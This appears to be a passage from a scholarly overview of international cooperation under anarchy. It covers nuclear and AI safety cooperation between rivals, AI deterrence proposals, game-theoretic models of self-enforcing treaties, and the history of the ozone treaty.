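In a later reply, Mearsheimer objected that Glaser's theory is about what states ought to do and doesn't explain what they actually do. This objection is less damaging than it looks because Mearsheimer himself assumes that states think strategically about survival, so good advice about how to survive should also predict much of their behavior. But governments often fail to act on their countries' interests, as the small American budget for disaster preparedness shows. Glaser's argument therefore establishes that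 anarchy permits cooperation on safety, but not whether governments will cooperate.

### Can interests change?

The writers discussed so far all take a state's basic interests as given. Constructivists instead hold that states form their interests and identities through their dealings with each other. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, argued that self-help is a practice that states have learned and could unlearn. On this view, states under anarchy behave differently towards friends than towards enemies, even when both have the same weapons.

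France and Germany are the best-known example. They fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, then built common institutions and stopped preparing to fight each other. Constructivists argue that what each country wanted from the other changed. Realists reply that both feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection, so they had strategic reasons to cooperate. Mearsheimer adds that when Germany reunified at the end of the Cold War, Britain and France immediately began to worry about its power, even though they had been its close allies for almost 45 years.

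The worry passed, and no arms race followed. Mearsheimer's theory doesn't predict this well, although the American troops who stayed in Europe may have helped. The change took decades and followed a catastrophic defeat, so rivals that must manage a dangerous technology within a few years can learn little from it.

### When a rival's accident hurts you

Safety differs from most of the goods that realists had in mind, because a rival's failure can harm you too. An unauthorised nuclear launch can start a war, and a virus that escapes from a laboratory can cross any border. In his main criticism of Grieco, Lieshout argues that a state should compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally even if the ally gains far more from the alliance.

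Suppose that without the earlier deal worth 3 and 5, each state expects to lose 4 from accidents. At k = 2, the first state's utility is −1 if it signs and −4 if it refuses, so it should sign. Only a state with k above 3.5 would prefer to refuse. A shared danger therefore makes even quite suspicious rivals willing to accept unequal terms.

Helping a rival make its weapons safer can also strengthen it in other ways. Suppose a state gains 3 from the rival's safer weapons, and the rival's own benefit from having fewer accidents doesn't change the balance of power. The gap that matters is then the military value of what the rival learns. If k, the weight the state puts on that gap, is 2, sharing is worthwhile as long as the leaked knowledge is worth less than 1.5. A government may therefore share one safety device and withhold another that would reveal more of military use, even if its fear of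 the rival is the same in both cases.

American decisions about nuclear safety broadly fit this account. In the early 1960s, at the height of the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both sides benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

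Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, compared this case with later ones involving Russia and China. He found that the outcomes depended largely on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides' experts trusted each other. A government can pass on a simple idea in a conversation, but transferring a complex system requires engineers to work together for a long time, and each side risks exposing secrets. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian laboratories built enough trust to cooperate on protecting nuclear material. In the 1990s, the United States declined to give China advanced controls for its warheads.

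A theory based only on the rival's strength would have predicted the reverse, since the Soviet Union threatened the United States far more in the 1960s than China did in the 1990s. Ding's explanation fits better, but it rests on a few cases that differed in many other ways. For example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both superpowers an unusually vivid reason to fear an accidental war.

More recent events favour the realists. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that scientific cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States led the world in nuclear technology and China was eager to learn. As late as 2016, the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. The danger of nuclear theft remains, but according to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that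 helped host a meeting of experts from both countries at the centre in July 2026, rivalry has since derailed the official work.

One explanation is that the gap in power between the United States and China has narrowed. Lieshout argues that states are less sensitive to unequal gains when their capabilities differ greatly, because no plausible deal would change which of them is stronger. The United States could help a much weaker China at little strategic risk, but it has more to lose by helping a near equal. If Lieshout is right, cooperation on safety will be hardest between the two leaders in a close technological race.

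### What could AI rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to research on AI safety. They consider four risks: that joint work will advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. The first two arise because much safety research also makes AI more useful. For instance, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and more capable.

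Bucknall and colleagues judge that research on verification carries less risk than most other work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the hardware behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. A method for measuring computing power probably doesn't make anybody's AI more capable. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival might hide a flaw in the method and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

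Shared protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident or standards for protecting models from theft, also seem relatively safe because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Cooperating on infrastructure for safety research is harder because it can often serve ordinary AI development as well. It is also harder to cooperate on testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological or nuclear weapon, because this requires knowledge that governments keep secret. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that Washington may be safer avoiding technical matters and discussing risk management and incident reporting.

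These are expert judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't estimate the benefits of each kind of cooperation. The benefits may be smallest where cooperation is easiest. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident reveals almost nothing a rival could use, but it does little to stop the rival's model from causing one. Verification is more promising because it could remove the fear of cheating that keeps states from accepting stricter limits.

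American and Chinese researchers have continued to cooperate on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on the subject, and that it has remained so since. Contact between the two governments has been much more limited, although in November 2024 their presidents agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

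### Restraint through deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of restraint that requires no trust, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to alarm its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them. The rivals could sabotage the project, for example through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence.

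The proposal fits neorealist premises well because it needs no enforcer and relies on each state's fear of falling behind. It also reduces the free-rider problem, since a state that expects a rival to dominate it has a large stake of its own in stopping the project.

But the threat of sabotage has to be very credible to deter a state. Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 5 if it succeeds. If the state would lose only its investment to sabotage, the project is worth attempting unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 80 percent. A state could lower that chance by hiding its data centres, burying them or spreading the work over many sites. It might also fear that a rival would dominate it if it held back, which would make the project even more attractive.

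Critics have focused on how little states can see of each other's AI projects. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. They could miss a real bid for dominance, or start a war by attacking a project that posed no such threat. Hatz finds related objections to nuclear comparisons in general, namely that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that the technology has uses throughout the economy. In Jervis's terms, the defensive and offensive versions look the same, since a data centre used to design medicines could also be used to train the system that a rival fears.

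Deterrence would also fail to address most safety problems. It punishes attempts to get decisively ahead, so two states advancing at the same reckless pace might never provoke each other. Neither would have a new reason to pay for testing or to delay a faulty model.

Mutual vulnerability might still help make an agreement possible. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in limiting proliferation. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and why restraint would benefit them all.

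## How can a treaty hold when nobody can enforce it?

Rivals that agree restraint is valuable still have to hold each other to it. A country taken to the International Court of Justice for breaking a treaty can refuse to appear, and nobody can force it to bear a punishment, according to a study of environmental treaties by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the others would react. Members also need a reason to keep their promises while they remain.

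### Why repeated dealings help

In the 1980s several political scientists argued that states can often keep agreements that nobody can enforce. The main works were Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) and *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), a collection edited by Kenneth Oye. They reasoned that states usually deal with each other again, so a state that cheats today may lose years of cooperation. Keeping an agreement can therefore be in a state's interest even in a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Two states can leave each other's satellites alone because each knows that if it attacked, it would lose its own.

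The linear game with ten actors shows how much patience this takes. Suppose all ten pay in every round until someone refuses, after which nobody ever pays again. Cooperation then brings each actor 2 a round, as before, while an actor who refuses gets 2.7 once and 0 afterwards. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because actors are impatient and because their dealings might end. Cooperating for ever is worth

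2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d),

and cheating is worth 2.7. Cooperation pays if 2/(1 − d) is at least 2.7, so d must be at least 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. An actor only needs to value the next round's payoff at about a quarter of today's.

Now suppose the others take so long to notice that the cheat collects 2.7 five times. Cheating is then worth 2.7(1 − d⁵)/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good only if d⁵ is 0.26 or more, so d must be at least 0.76.

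Fearon derives the same condition for continuous time. With these payoffs, cooperation holds only if the discount rate multiplied by the delay before the others respond is no more than about 1.35. Halving the delay therefore does as much for cooperation as halving the rate at which governments discount the future. A state with an annual discount rate of 5 percent would cooperate even if it could cheat unnoticed for 27 years. But a leader with the same discount rate who has a one in four chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, would cooperate only if the others responded within about four years. Inspection matters most when leaders are short-sighted or when cheating is easy to hide, as it may be for a developer that conceals what its AI model can do.

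A slow response weakens a treaty even when everyone can see the violation. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to take effect in December 2003, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before then. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, treats this as a success for the WTO because a credible threat was enough. He adds that the long delay before the threatened punishment probably made the violation worthwhile.

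Cold War arms control advanced as it became easier to check compliance. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because it expected them to spy. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could easily detect without entering the other's territory. If one side resumed testing, the other could do the same. Satellites later let each side count the other's missile launchers, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit them.

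International institutions can help a treaty hold even if they cannot punish violators. Regular meetings make states more confident that they will deal with each other again, and inspections and reports expose cheating sooner. This is the main institutionalist reply to the realists' fear of cheating.

### Punishment that hurts the punishers

The threat to stop paying for ever doesn't deter an actor who expects the others to back down. If one of the ten actors cheats, the other nine still net 1.7 each by continuing to pay and would get 0 by stopping. The cheat can then propose to forget the matter and start again, and the others have good reason to agree.

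A more credible punishment would leave the punishers no worse off than forgiveness. For example, the cheat might have to pay alone for one round before everyone resumes paying. This works with the two actors in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each payment gives both of them 0.7. The victim gets 0.7 in the punishment round, compared with 0.4 in a round of cooperation, so it would rather punish than forgive. But with ten actors, where each payment gives everyone 0.3, each punisher would get 0.3 instead of 2 and would rather forgive.

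In general, the punishers are willing to impose this penalty if b is at least bN − 1, so the number of actors can't exceed 1 + 1/b. With b at 0.3, the limit is four. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, uses the linear game to prove Olson's conjecture that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Depending on the problem, the limit can be fewer than three countries or 200 or more. In the simple version here, 200 countries could cooperate only if b were about 0.005, and they would then gain almost nothing.

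Withholding a public good also punishes indiscriminately. If a country responds to a rival's pollution by polluting more, it harms every other country, including those that complied with the treaty. Many proposals for stronger treaties therefore rely on trade or financial measures, which governments can direct at the offender.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

States must choose an agreement before they can keep it, and they usually disagree about which one. Fearon models this as a standoff in which two states prefer either of two deals to none, but each holds out for the deal that favours it. Once one gives in, they face the repeated prisoner's dilemma described above.

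Patience makes the treaty easier to keep but harder to reach. A patient state gains more from holding out, because it expects to enjoy the better terms for many years, and it loses less by waiting another year. In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses 5 a year during the standoff, and gets 0 a year from the worse deal or 1 from the better one. If neither gives in at once, the average wait for an agreement is 0.1 divided by the discount rate, or one year at a rate of 10 percent and five years at 2 percent.

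The Uruguay Round of world trade talks stalled repeatedly while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them. He interprets part of the nuclear arms race the same way. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power cheaply.

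Fearon's model allows only two deals, while real negotiators can often agree on something in between. He acknowledges that theory gives no clear answer in that case, and that in some models the parties agree immediately. He also had no good way to measure how patient governments were, so his cases illustrate the argument more than they test it. The cases still weaken the idea that states with a long future together will easily cooperate.

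His model also explains why historians may find few negotiations that failed over fears of cheating. States that expect a treaty to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so talks may never start.

### How many countries will join?

Repeated dealings can explain why members keep their promises, but not why a country would join when it could benefit as an outsider. Barrett (1994) modelled this choice, and McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, set out a simple version using the linear game. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then act together, contributing only if they gain as a group, while outsiders contribute nothing.

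In the group of ten, any of the four payers would gain by dropping out if the other three kept paying. But those three would then lose 0.1 each, so in Barrett's model they would stop too. The one who left would get 0 instead of the 0.2 it gets by staying, so all four keep paying.

Suppose each treaty member contributes 1 unit, and each contribution gives every country a benefit of b. With s members, each member's net gain is bs − 1, so contributing is worthwhile only if s is at least 1/b. The stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members that meets this condition. If there are 100 countries and b is 0.021, then 1/b is about 47.6, so the treaty has 48 members. Each member receives 48 × 0.021 = 1.008 and contributes 1, for a net gain of 0.008. Each of the 52 outsiders gains the full 1.008.

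With 48 members, no country gains by leaving or joining. If a member left, the remaining 47 would each get only 0.987 for a payment of 1, so they would stop paying and the leaver would net 0 instead of 0.008. A forty-ninth member would net 0.029, much less than the 1.008 it gets by staying out. If all 100 countries paid, each would net 1.1, but any of them could then leave without causing the others to stop paying.

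In this model, the treaty is smaller when cooperation is worth more. If b rises to 0.35, three members are enough to make paying worthwhile, since each gets 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 for a cost of 1. If one of the three left, the other two would get only 0.7 each and stop paying. A fourth member would net 0.4 by joining, compared with 1.05 by staying out.

| 100 countries | b = 0.021 | b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
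| Members of the stable treaty | 48 | 3 |
| Gain for each member | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Gain for each outsider | 1.008 | 1.05 |
| Gain for each country if all paid | 1.1 | 34 |
| Share of the possible total gain achieved | 48% | 3% |

Barrett concluded that countries will cooperate most when the world needs it least. A country joins a treaty only if the treaty would collapse without it. When each payment does a lot of good, a few countries can profitably go ahead by themselves, so the others can leave the work to them.

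The result also holds when countries can choose how much to contribute, rather than paying everything or nothing. In the FAO study's version, each country decides how much pollution to cut, and further cuts become steadily more expensive. With ten countries and no treaty, each cuts 40 units and gains 3,800. The stable treaty has three members, who each cut 120 units and gain 4,600. The seven outsiders each still cut 40 and gain 6,200. The total gain rises from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would bring 200,000.

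These models don't predict which countries will join. Each country would rather stay out, so deciding who joins is a game of chicken in which they could all end up waiting for one another. The FAO study suggests that this is less of a problem when countries differ, because those with the most to gain are the most likely to join.

The models also assume that members can see whether the others have paid. If they can't, a country could join the treaty with 48 members, secretly pay nothing and get 0.987 instead of 0.008. McEvoy and Stranlund let the members pay for an independent inspector who can fine cheats. Suppose this costs each member 0.04. The treaty then needs 50 members to be worthwhile, because 49 would get 1.029 each for a total cost of 1.04. The two extra members more than make up for the cost of inspection, so the world's total gain rises slightly, from 52.8 to 53. McEvoy and Stranlund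 find that costly enforcement can raise the total gain if there are enough countries, but it also prevents some treaties that would otherwise have formed.

Barrett argues that deterring free riding is the real difficulty, and that a treaty able to do so can also enforce compliance without additional measures. Harstad argues in *On International Cooperation* (2024) that compliance can be harder to achieve than participation. A country that openly stays out can expect the others to adjust at once, while one that cheats secretly can expect the others to keep contributing until they find out. Harstad's view is reasonable for treaties whose members can't quickly detect a violation, and Barrett's is reasonable for the rest.

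### Making it costly to stay out

Negotiators can try to make every country indispensable by having a treaty take effect only if enough countries ratify it. If the treaty with b at 0.021 required all 100 countries, each would gain 1.1 by ratifying and 0 by refusing, so all would join. But if one refused, the other 99 would each gain 1.079 by dropping the requirement and going ahead, so the country that refused could expect to gain 2.079 as a free rider. A lower threshold is easier to believe but leaves more countries outside. Barrett judges that the threshold in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had little effect on what countries did.

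Members can also restrict trade with outsiders, as the ozone treaty did for the chemicals it controlled. In the example with 100 countries, a country that joins a treaty that would survive without it loses 0.979, because it pays 1 and gets back 0.021. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.015. Forty-eight members could impose a loss of only 0.72, so outsiders would stay out. With 66 members, the loss would be 0.99, and the remaining countries would all want to join. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions can make every country prefer to join if enough others do. Joining then becomes an assurance game, even though paying for the public good is still a prisoner's dilemma.

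The hard part is reaching the tipping point, because trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. If a member loses 0.005 for each outsider it penalises, the 48 members would lose 0.26 each by penalising all 52 outsiders. They gain only 0.008 each from the treaty, so their threat would not be credible. Two or three very large economies could start from a stronger position, because losing access to their markets would hurt outsiders more.

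William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would cut emissions and penalize imports from countries that stay out. Nordhaus (2015) tested the idea in *Climate Clubs* with economic theory and an empirical model. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts, but in the model, small trade penalties on outsiders produced a large, stable coalition that made deep cuts.

A tariff is a more credible punishment than extra pollution because it mainly hurts the outsider. A large group of importers may benefit from a small tariff if foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. But outsiders could retaliate with their own tariffs. The penalty must also grow with the cost of complying with the treaty. In the linear game, if the treaty's costs and benefits to its members were both five times as large, the penalty would need to be five times as large too.

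Barrett warns that severe trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A charge based on the emissions from making each product, like the European Union's carbon border charge, may seem fairer than a general tariff, but it is harder to calculate because two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions if their makers use different sources of electricity. Such a charge mainly protects domestic producers from being undercut, and it doesn't remove a country's reason to free ride on cuts made elsewhere.

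### Paying others, and setting the terms

Instead of penalising outsiders, members could pay them to join. The 48 members in the example could afford to recruit a forty-ninth, which would need at least 0.979 in compensation and whose own payment would be worth 1.008 to the other members combined. But the treaty could then survive the loss of any one country, so an original member could leave and get 1.008, compared with about 0.009 if it stayed. Somebody would still have to make the rich countries pay, which helps explain Barrett's conclusion that compensation by itself does almost nothing to increase the cooperation a treaty can sustain.

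Compensation is more useful when countries have different interests. If a treaty would benefit the world but leave one country worse off, the others can share their gains with that country. This solves the problem of dividing the benefits, but the countries that promised the money still need a reason to pay it.

The length of a treaty also affects how much countries invest in clean technology. Suppose the technology costs a country 4 and would save it 6 when it has to cut emissions. If the treaty expires soon, negotiators may give the country a stricter limit next time because its costs are lower. If this takes away half the saving, the country keeps only 3 and doesn't invest. Harstad shows that short agreements can discourage investment so much that countries end up worse off than with no agreement. A longer agreement avoids this but sets limits decades ahead, before anyone knows what they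 should be.

Yet the harm done by short agreements can help to attract members. In Harstad's model, a large coalition prefers a long agreement, but if some countries stay out, the coalition may choose a short one in the hope that more will join later. A country tempted to free ride knows that refusing to join may lead to a short agreement with little investment, which would hurt it too. The coalition can therefore be larger than in Barrett's model. This works only if countries expect the others to respond this way, and Harstad notes that two global climate agreements provide very little evidence for testing such theories.

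A treaty can also attract more members by requiring less of them. Harstad cites Finus and Maus, who observed that "modesty may pay". In the FAO's ten-country example, suppose the members agree to count only 35 percent of their combined benefit when they set their cuts. If all ten join, each cuts 140 units and gains 11,550. If one left, the other nine would each cut 126, and the one that left would gain slightly less, 11,540, so all ten stay. Their total gain is 115,500, about twice what the world gets from the more ambitious treaty with three members, but far below the 200,000 from full cooperation.

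### A leading power that pays

One powerful country may care enough about a public good to provide it without a treaty. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. A stabilising country would have kept its markets open to other countries' goods and lent to them during the crisis. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open world economy depends on a single dominant state, or hegemon.

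A hegemon of this kind makes the world a privileged group in Olson's sense. The theory implies that cooperation should weaken as the hegemon declines, because its share of the benefit shrinks and it eventually stops contributing. Keohane disagreed, arguing in *After Hegemony* that institutions built under American leadership could survive its decline because they are easier to maintain than to create and still give governments useful information about each other.

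Duncan Snidal made a more basic criticism in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He pointed out that a few large states may provide a public good together even if none would provide it alone. In Barrett's model, for example, three countries can sustain a treaty when b is 0.35, even though none would contribute alone. Cooperation might even improve as a hegemon declines, because other states acquire larger stakes in it. Snidal also questioned whether the goods that hegemons provide are really public. Countries can exclude others from trade agreements, and a dominant state may force weaker ones to pay for an order that mainly serves its own interests.

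Kindleberger's evidence came mostly from one period, the years between the world wars, when banking failures and war debts would have made cooperation difficult in any case. Snidal showed that a hegemon isn't necessary in theory, but not that a small group will agree on how to share the cost. Fearon's model suggests that they may spend years arguing about it.

### Do states promise only what is easy?

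States seem to keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars argued that this compliance requires little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and unexpected social or economic change. They therefore recommended clearer rules, technical help and greater openness, and saw little use for sanctions.

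Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute the reason. States choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid those that would be hard to keep. Downs and colleagues compare them to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it switched to easier music.

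They argue that how much punishment a treaty needs depends on the depth of cooperation, meaning how far the treaty makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. A state that promises to do what it had already planned has no reason to cheat. As a treaty becomes deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment must be stronger.

Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, they can sustain a 5 percent cut if any cheating leads to two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, but even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

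The history of arms control gives some support to this view. SALT II, which the superpowers negotiated in the 1970s, reduced missile launchers and bombers but let each side put more warheads on its missiles. Downs and colleagues calculate that it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Its limits were close to what both sides had already planned, so good compliance would have been little evidence of their willingness to make sacrifices.

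In trade, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement. Under the rules that preceded the WTO, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to cut trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they also made authorisation automatic unless every member objected. This fits the theory, although governments might have wanted a better dispute system for other reasons.

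Some treaties, such as the first START treaty, fit the theory less well. START cut the superpowers' nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent without providing for any punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that it might have made deep cuts anyway. They may be right, but their theory is hard to test if any deep treaty without punishment can be explained by a change in what its members wanted. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so every measure of a treaty's depth has to estimate it.

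Fearon also objects that if weak enforcement were keeping states from large benefits, their leaders should be unhappy about it and looking for better ways to check compliance. He finds some evidence of this in the early Cold War, but thinks disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle. Many American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they thought the Soviet Union would accept, so better inspection alone would not have produced a treaty.

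Rules on oil pollution offer a better test, because governments changed how they enforced them. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea. It had little success, and tankers often discharged many times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo, so owners had good reason not to install them. But port officials could bar or detain ships that lacked the required certificate, and a day's detention cost a tanker's operator about $20,000. Almost all tankers complied. The new rules made violations easier to see and more expensive, so the case can't show which change mattered more.

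## Why did the ozone treaty work?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, suggests that states sometimes promise to do difficult things. Its members agreed to halve their use of a family of chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans worldwide, and soon afterwards agreed to give them up entirely. Within two decades 183 countries had ratified it. Almost everyone agrees that it succeeded, but economists disagree about how much of the success came from the treaty, because the largest user of the chemicals had good reasons of its own to stop.

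### From spray cans to a treaty

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls it the classic example of a public good. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the 1930s because the alternatives were flammable or toxic, and later used them in aerosol sprays, air conditioners and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so the damage continues long after emissions stop.

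The United States, which then used nearly half of the world's CFCs, acted first. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* recounts that American shoppers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and that in 1978 the government banned CFCs as propellants except for essential uses. Voters seldom reward prevention, but skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is only a small inconvenience.

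European governments thought the evidence too speculative to justify a ban on CFC aerosols. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. American enthusiasm faded. In 1982 members of the US delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. A year later the United States proposed that other countries copy its ban, which would have protected Americans at little extra cost to them.

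In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. By 1987 the ozone hole was as large as the United States. The White House budget office was still sceptical of strict controls, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured them. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost.

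The United States asked for a 95 percent cut in CFCs and the European Community for a freeze. In Montreal in September 1987 they compromised on a 50 percent cut from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, and agreed to freeze halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992. The treaty took effect in January 1989, and its members tightened it quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production and use of the main CFCs by 2000. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) reports that by 1995 the treaty covered 95 substances, and that rich countries had to stop making the five main CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. In 2007 the members brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which also deplete ozone.

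Sunstein reports that by the mid-2000s, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent, and their atmospheric concentration had been declining since 1994. The ozone layer recovers slowly. In the 1990s the OECD expected it to recover by about 2040, but a decade later scientists expected the layer as a whole to recover by 2050 and the Antarctic hole by 2068.

### What the United States stood to gain

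When the treaty was being negotiated, the EPA estimated what it would be worth to the United States, and what the same controls would be worth if the United States adopted them alone. Barrett later put these estimates in a table, which Sunstein reproduces. Monetary values are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries join the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
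| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about 65 times what it spent. The world was therefore what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it even if that member pays the whole cost.

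The EPA may have overstated the benefit. It counted deaths up to 2165, expecting more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer without controls, and a low discount rate gave those distant deaths a large present value. A rough estimate for the whole world, which counts benefits only up to 2060, is that the treaty prevents 333,500 deaths from skin cancer. But even if the EPA's estimate of the benefit was sixty times too high, the benefit to the United States of acting alone would still have exceeded the cost.

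Sunstein concludes that the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, and on these figures he is right, because its own cuts were justified even if no other country acted. But the United States could not have saved the ozone layer alone. As other countries' emissions grew, American cuts would have made almost no difference by 2100, so unilateral action would mainly have delayed the damage. Other countries' participation was worth a further $2.2 trillion to Americans, at no extra cost by the EPA's estimate, which gave the United States a strong incentive to persuade them to join.

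These figures don't fully explain American behaviour. If unilateral cuts were such a bargain, the government should have made them without waiting for a treaty. Sunstein says that the United States had essentially complied in advance, but the treaty measured its 50 percent cut from 1986 levels, so reductions from the aerosol ban eight years earlier could not count towards it. The government resisted new controls in the early 1980s and changed course only after the discovery of the ozone hole and the work of its own economists.

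Other countries had less to gain. European governments wanted only a freeze on CFCs. Many developing countries could expect smaller health benefits because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. The treaty had to give these countries other reasons to join.

### Closing the market to outsiders

When some countries cut production, it can shift to others, which economists call trade leakage. If treaty members close their CFC factories while outsiders keep theirs open, the outsiders can expand and sell to the members' customers.

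The ozone treaty limits each country's consumption as well as its production, so a country can't meet its obligations by closing a factory and buying the same chemicals abroad. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 therefore consumes 90.

The treaty also bans trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them. A country that stayed out would lose both its export markets and its suppliers among the members. Each new member increased this loss for the countries still outside, so joining came to resemble an assurance game.

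Leakage makes it harder for a country to protect the ozone layer alone, but Barrett argues that it also made the members' threat to ban trade with outsiders credible. A ban would have cost the members too, but they had a reason to impose it because outsiders could otherwise undo their CFC cuts by producing more. According to Barrett, the members never had to impose the ban.

It helped that customs officers could apply the trade ban to a fairly narrow range of goods. The negotiators had also planned to ban goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, but the members dropped this plan after experts judged it impractical. Barrett thinks the remaining ban may violate world trade rules against discrimination, although no country had complained when he wrote in 1999.

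### Paying poorer countries

During the negotiations, India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90 percent of its CFCs. The 1987 treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person ten extra years to comply. It promised them help but left the details for later.

In London in 1990, the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, to which rich countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of payments. The fund covers the extra cost of complying by using a substitute instead of a CFC. Barrett argues that these payments also made the trade ban fairer, because without them the ban would have punished countries that had little interest in protecting the ozone layer.

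India shows how the two measures worked together. It had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, and at first it refused to join the treaty. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India signed in 1992, after its potential export market had shrunk and the members had promised to help pay for its phase-out. Because India faced both measures, its decision can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

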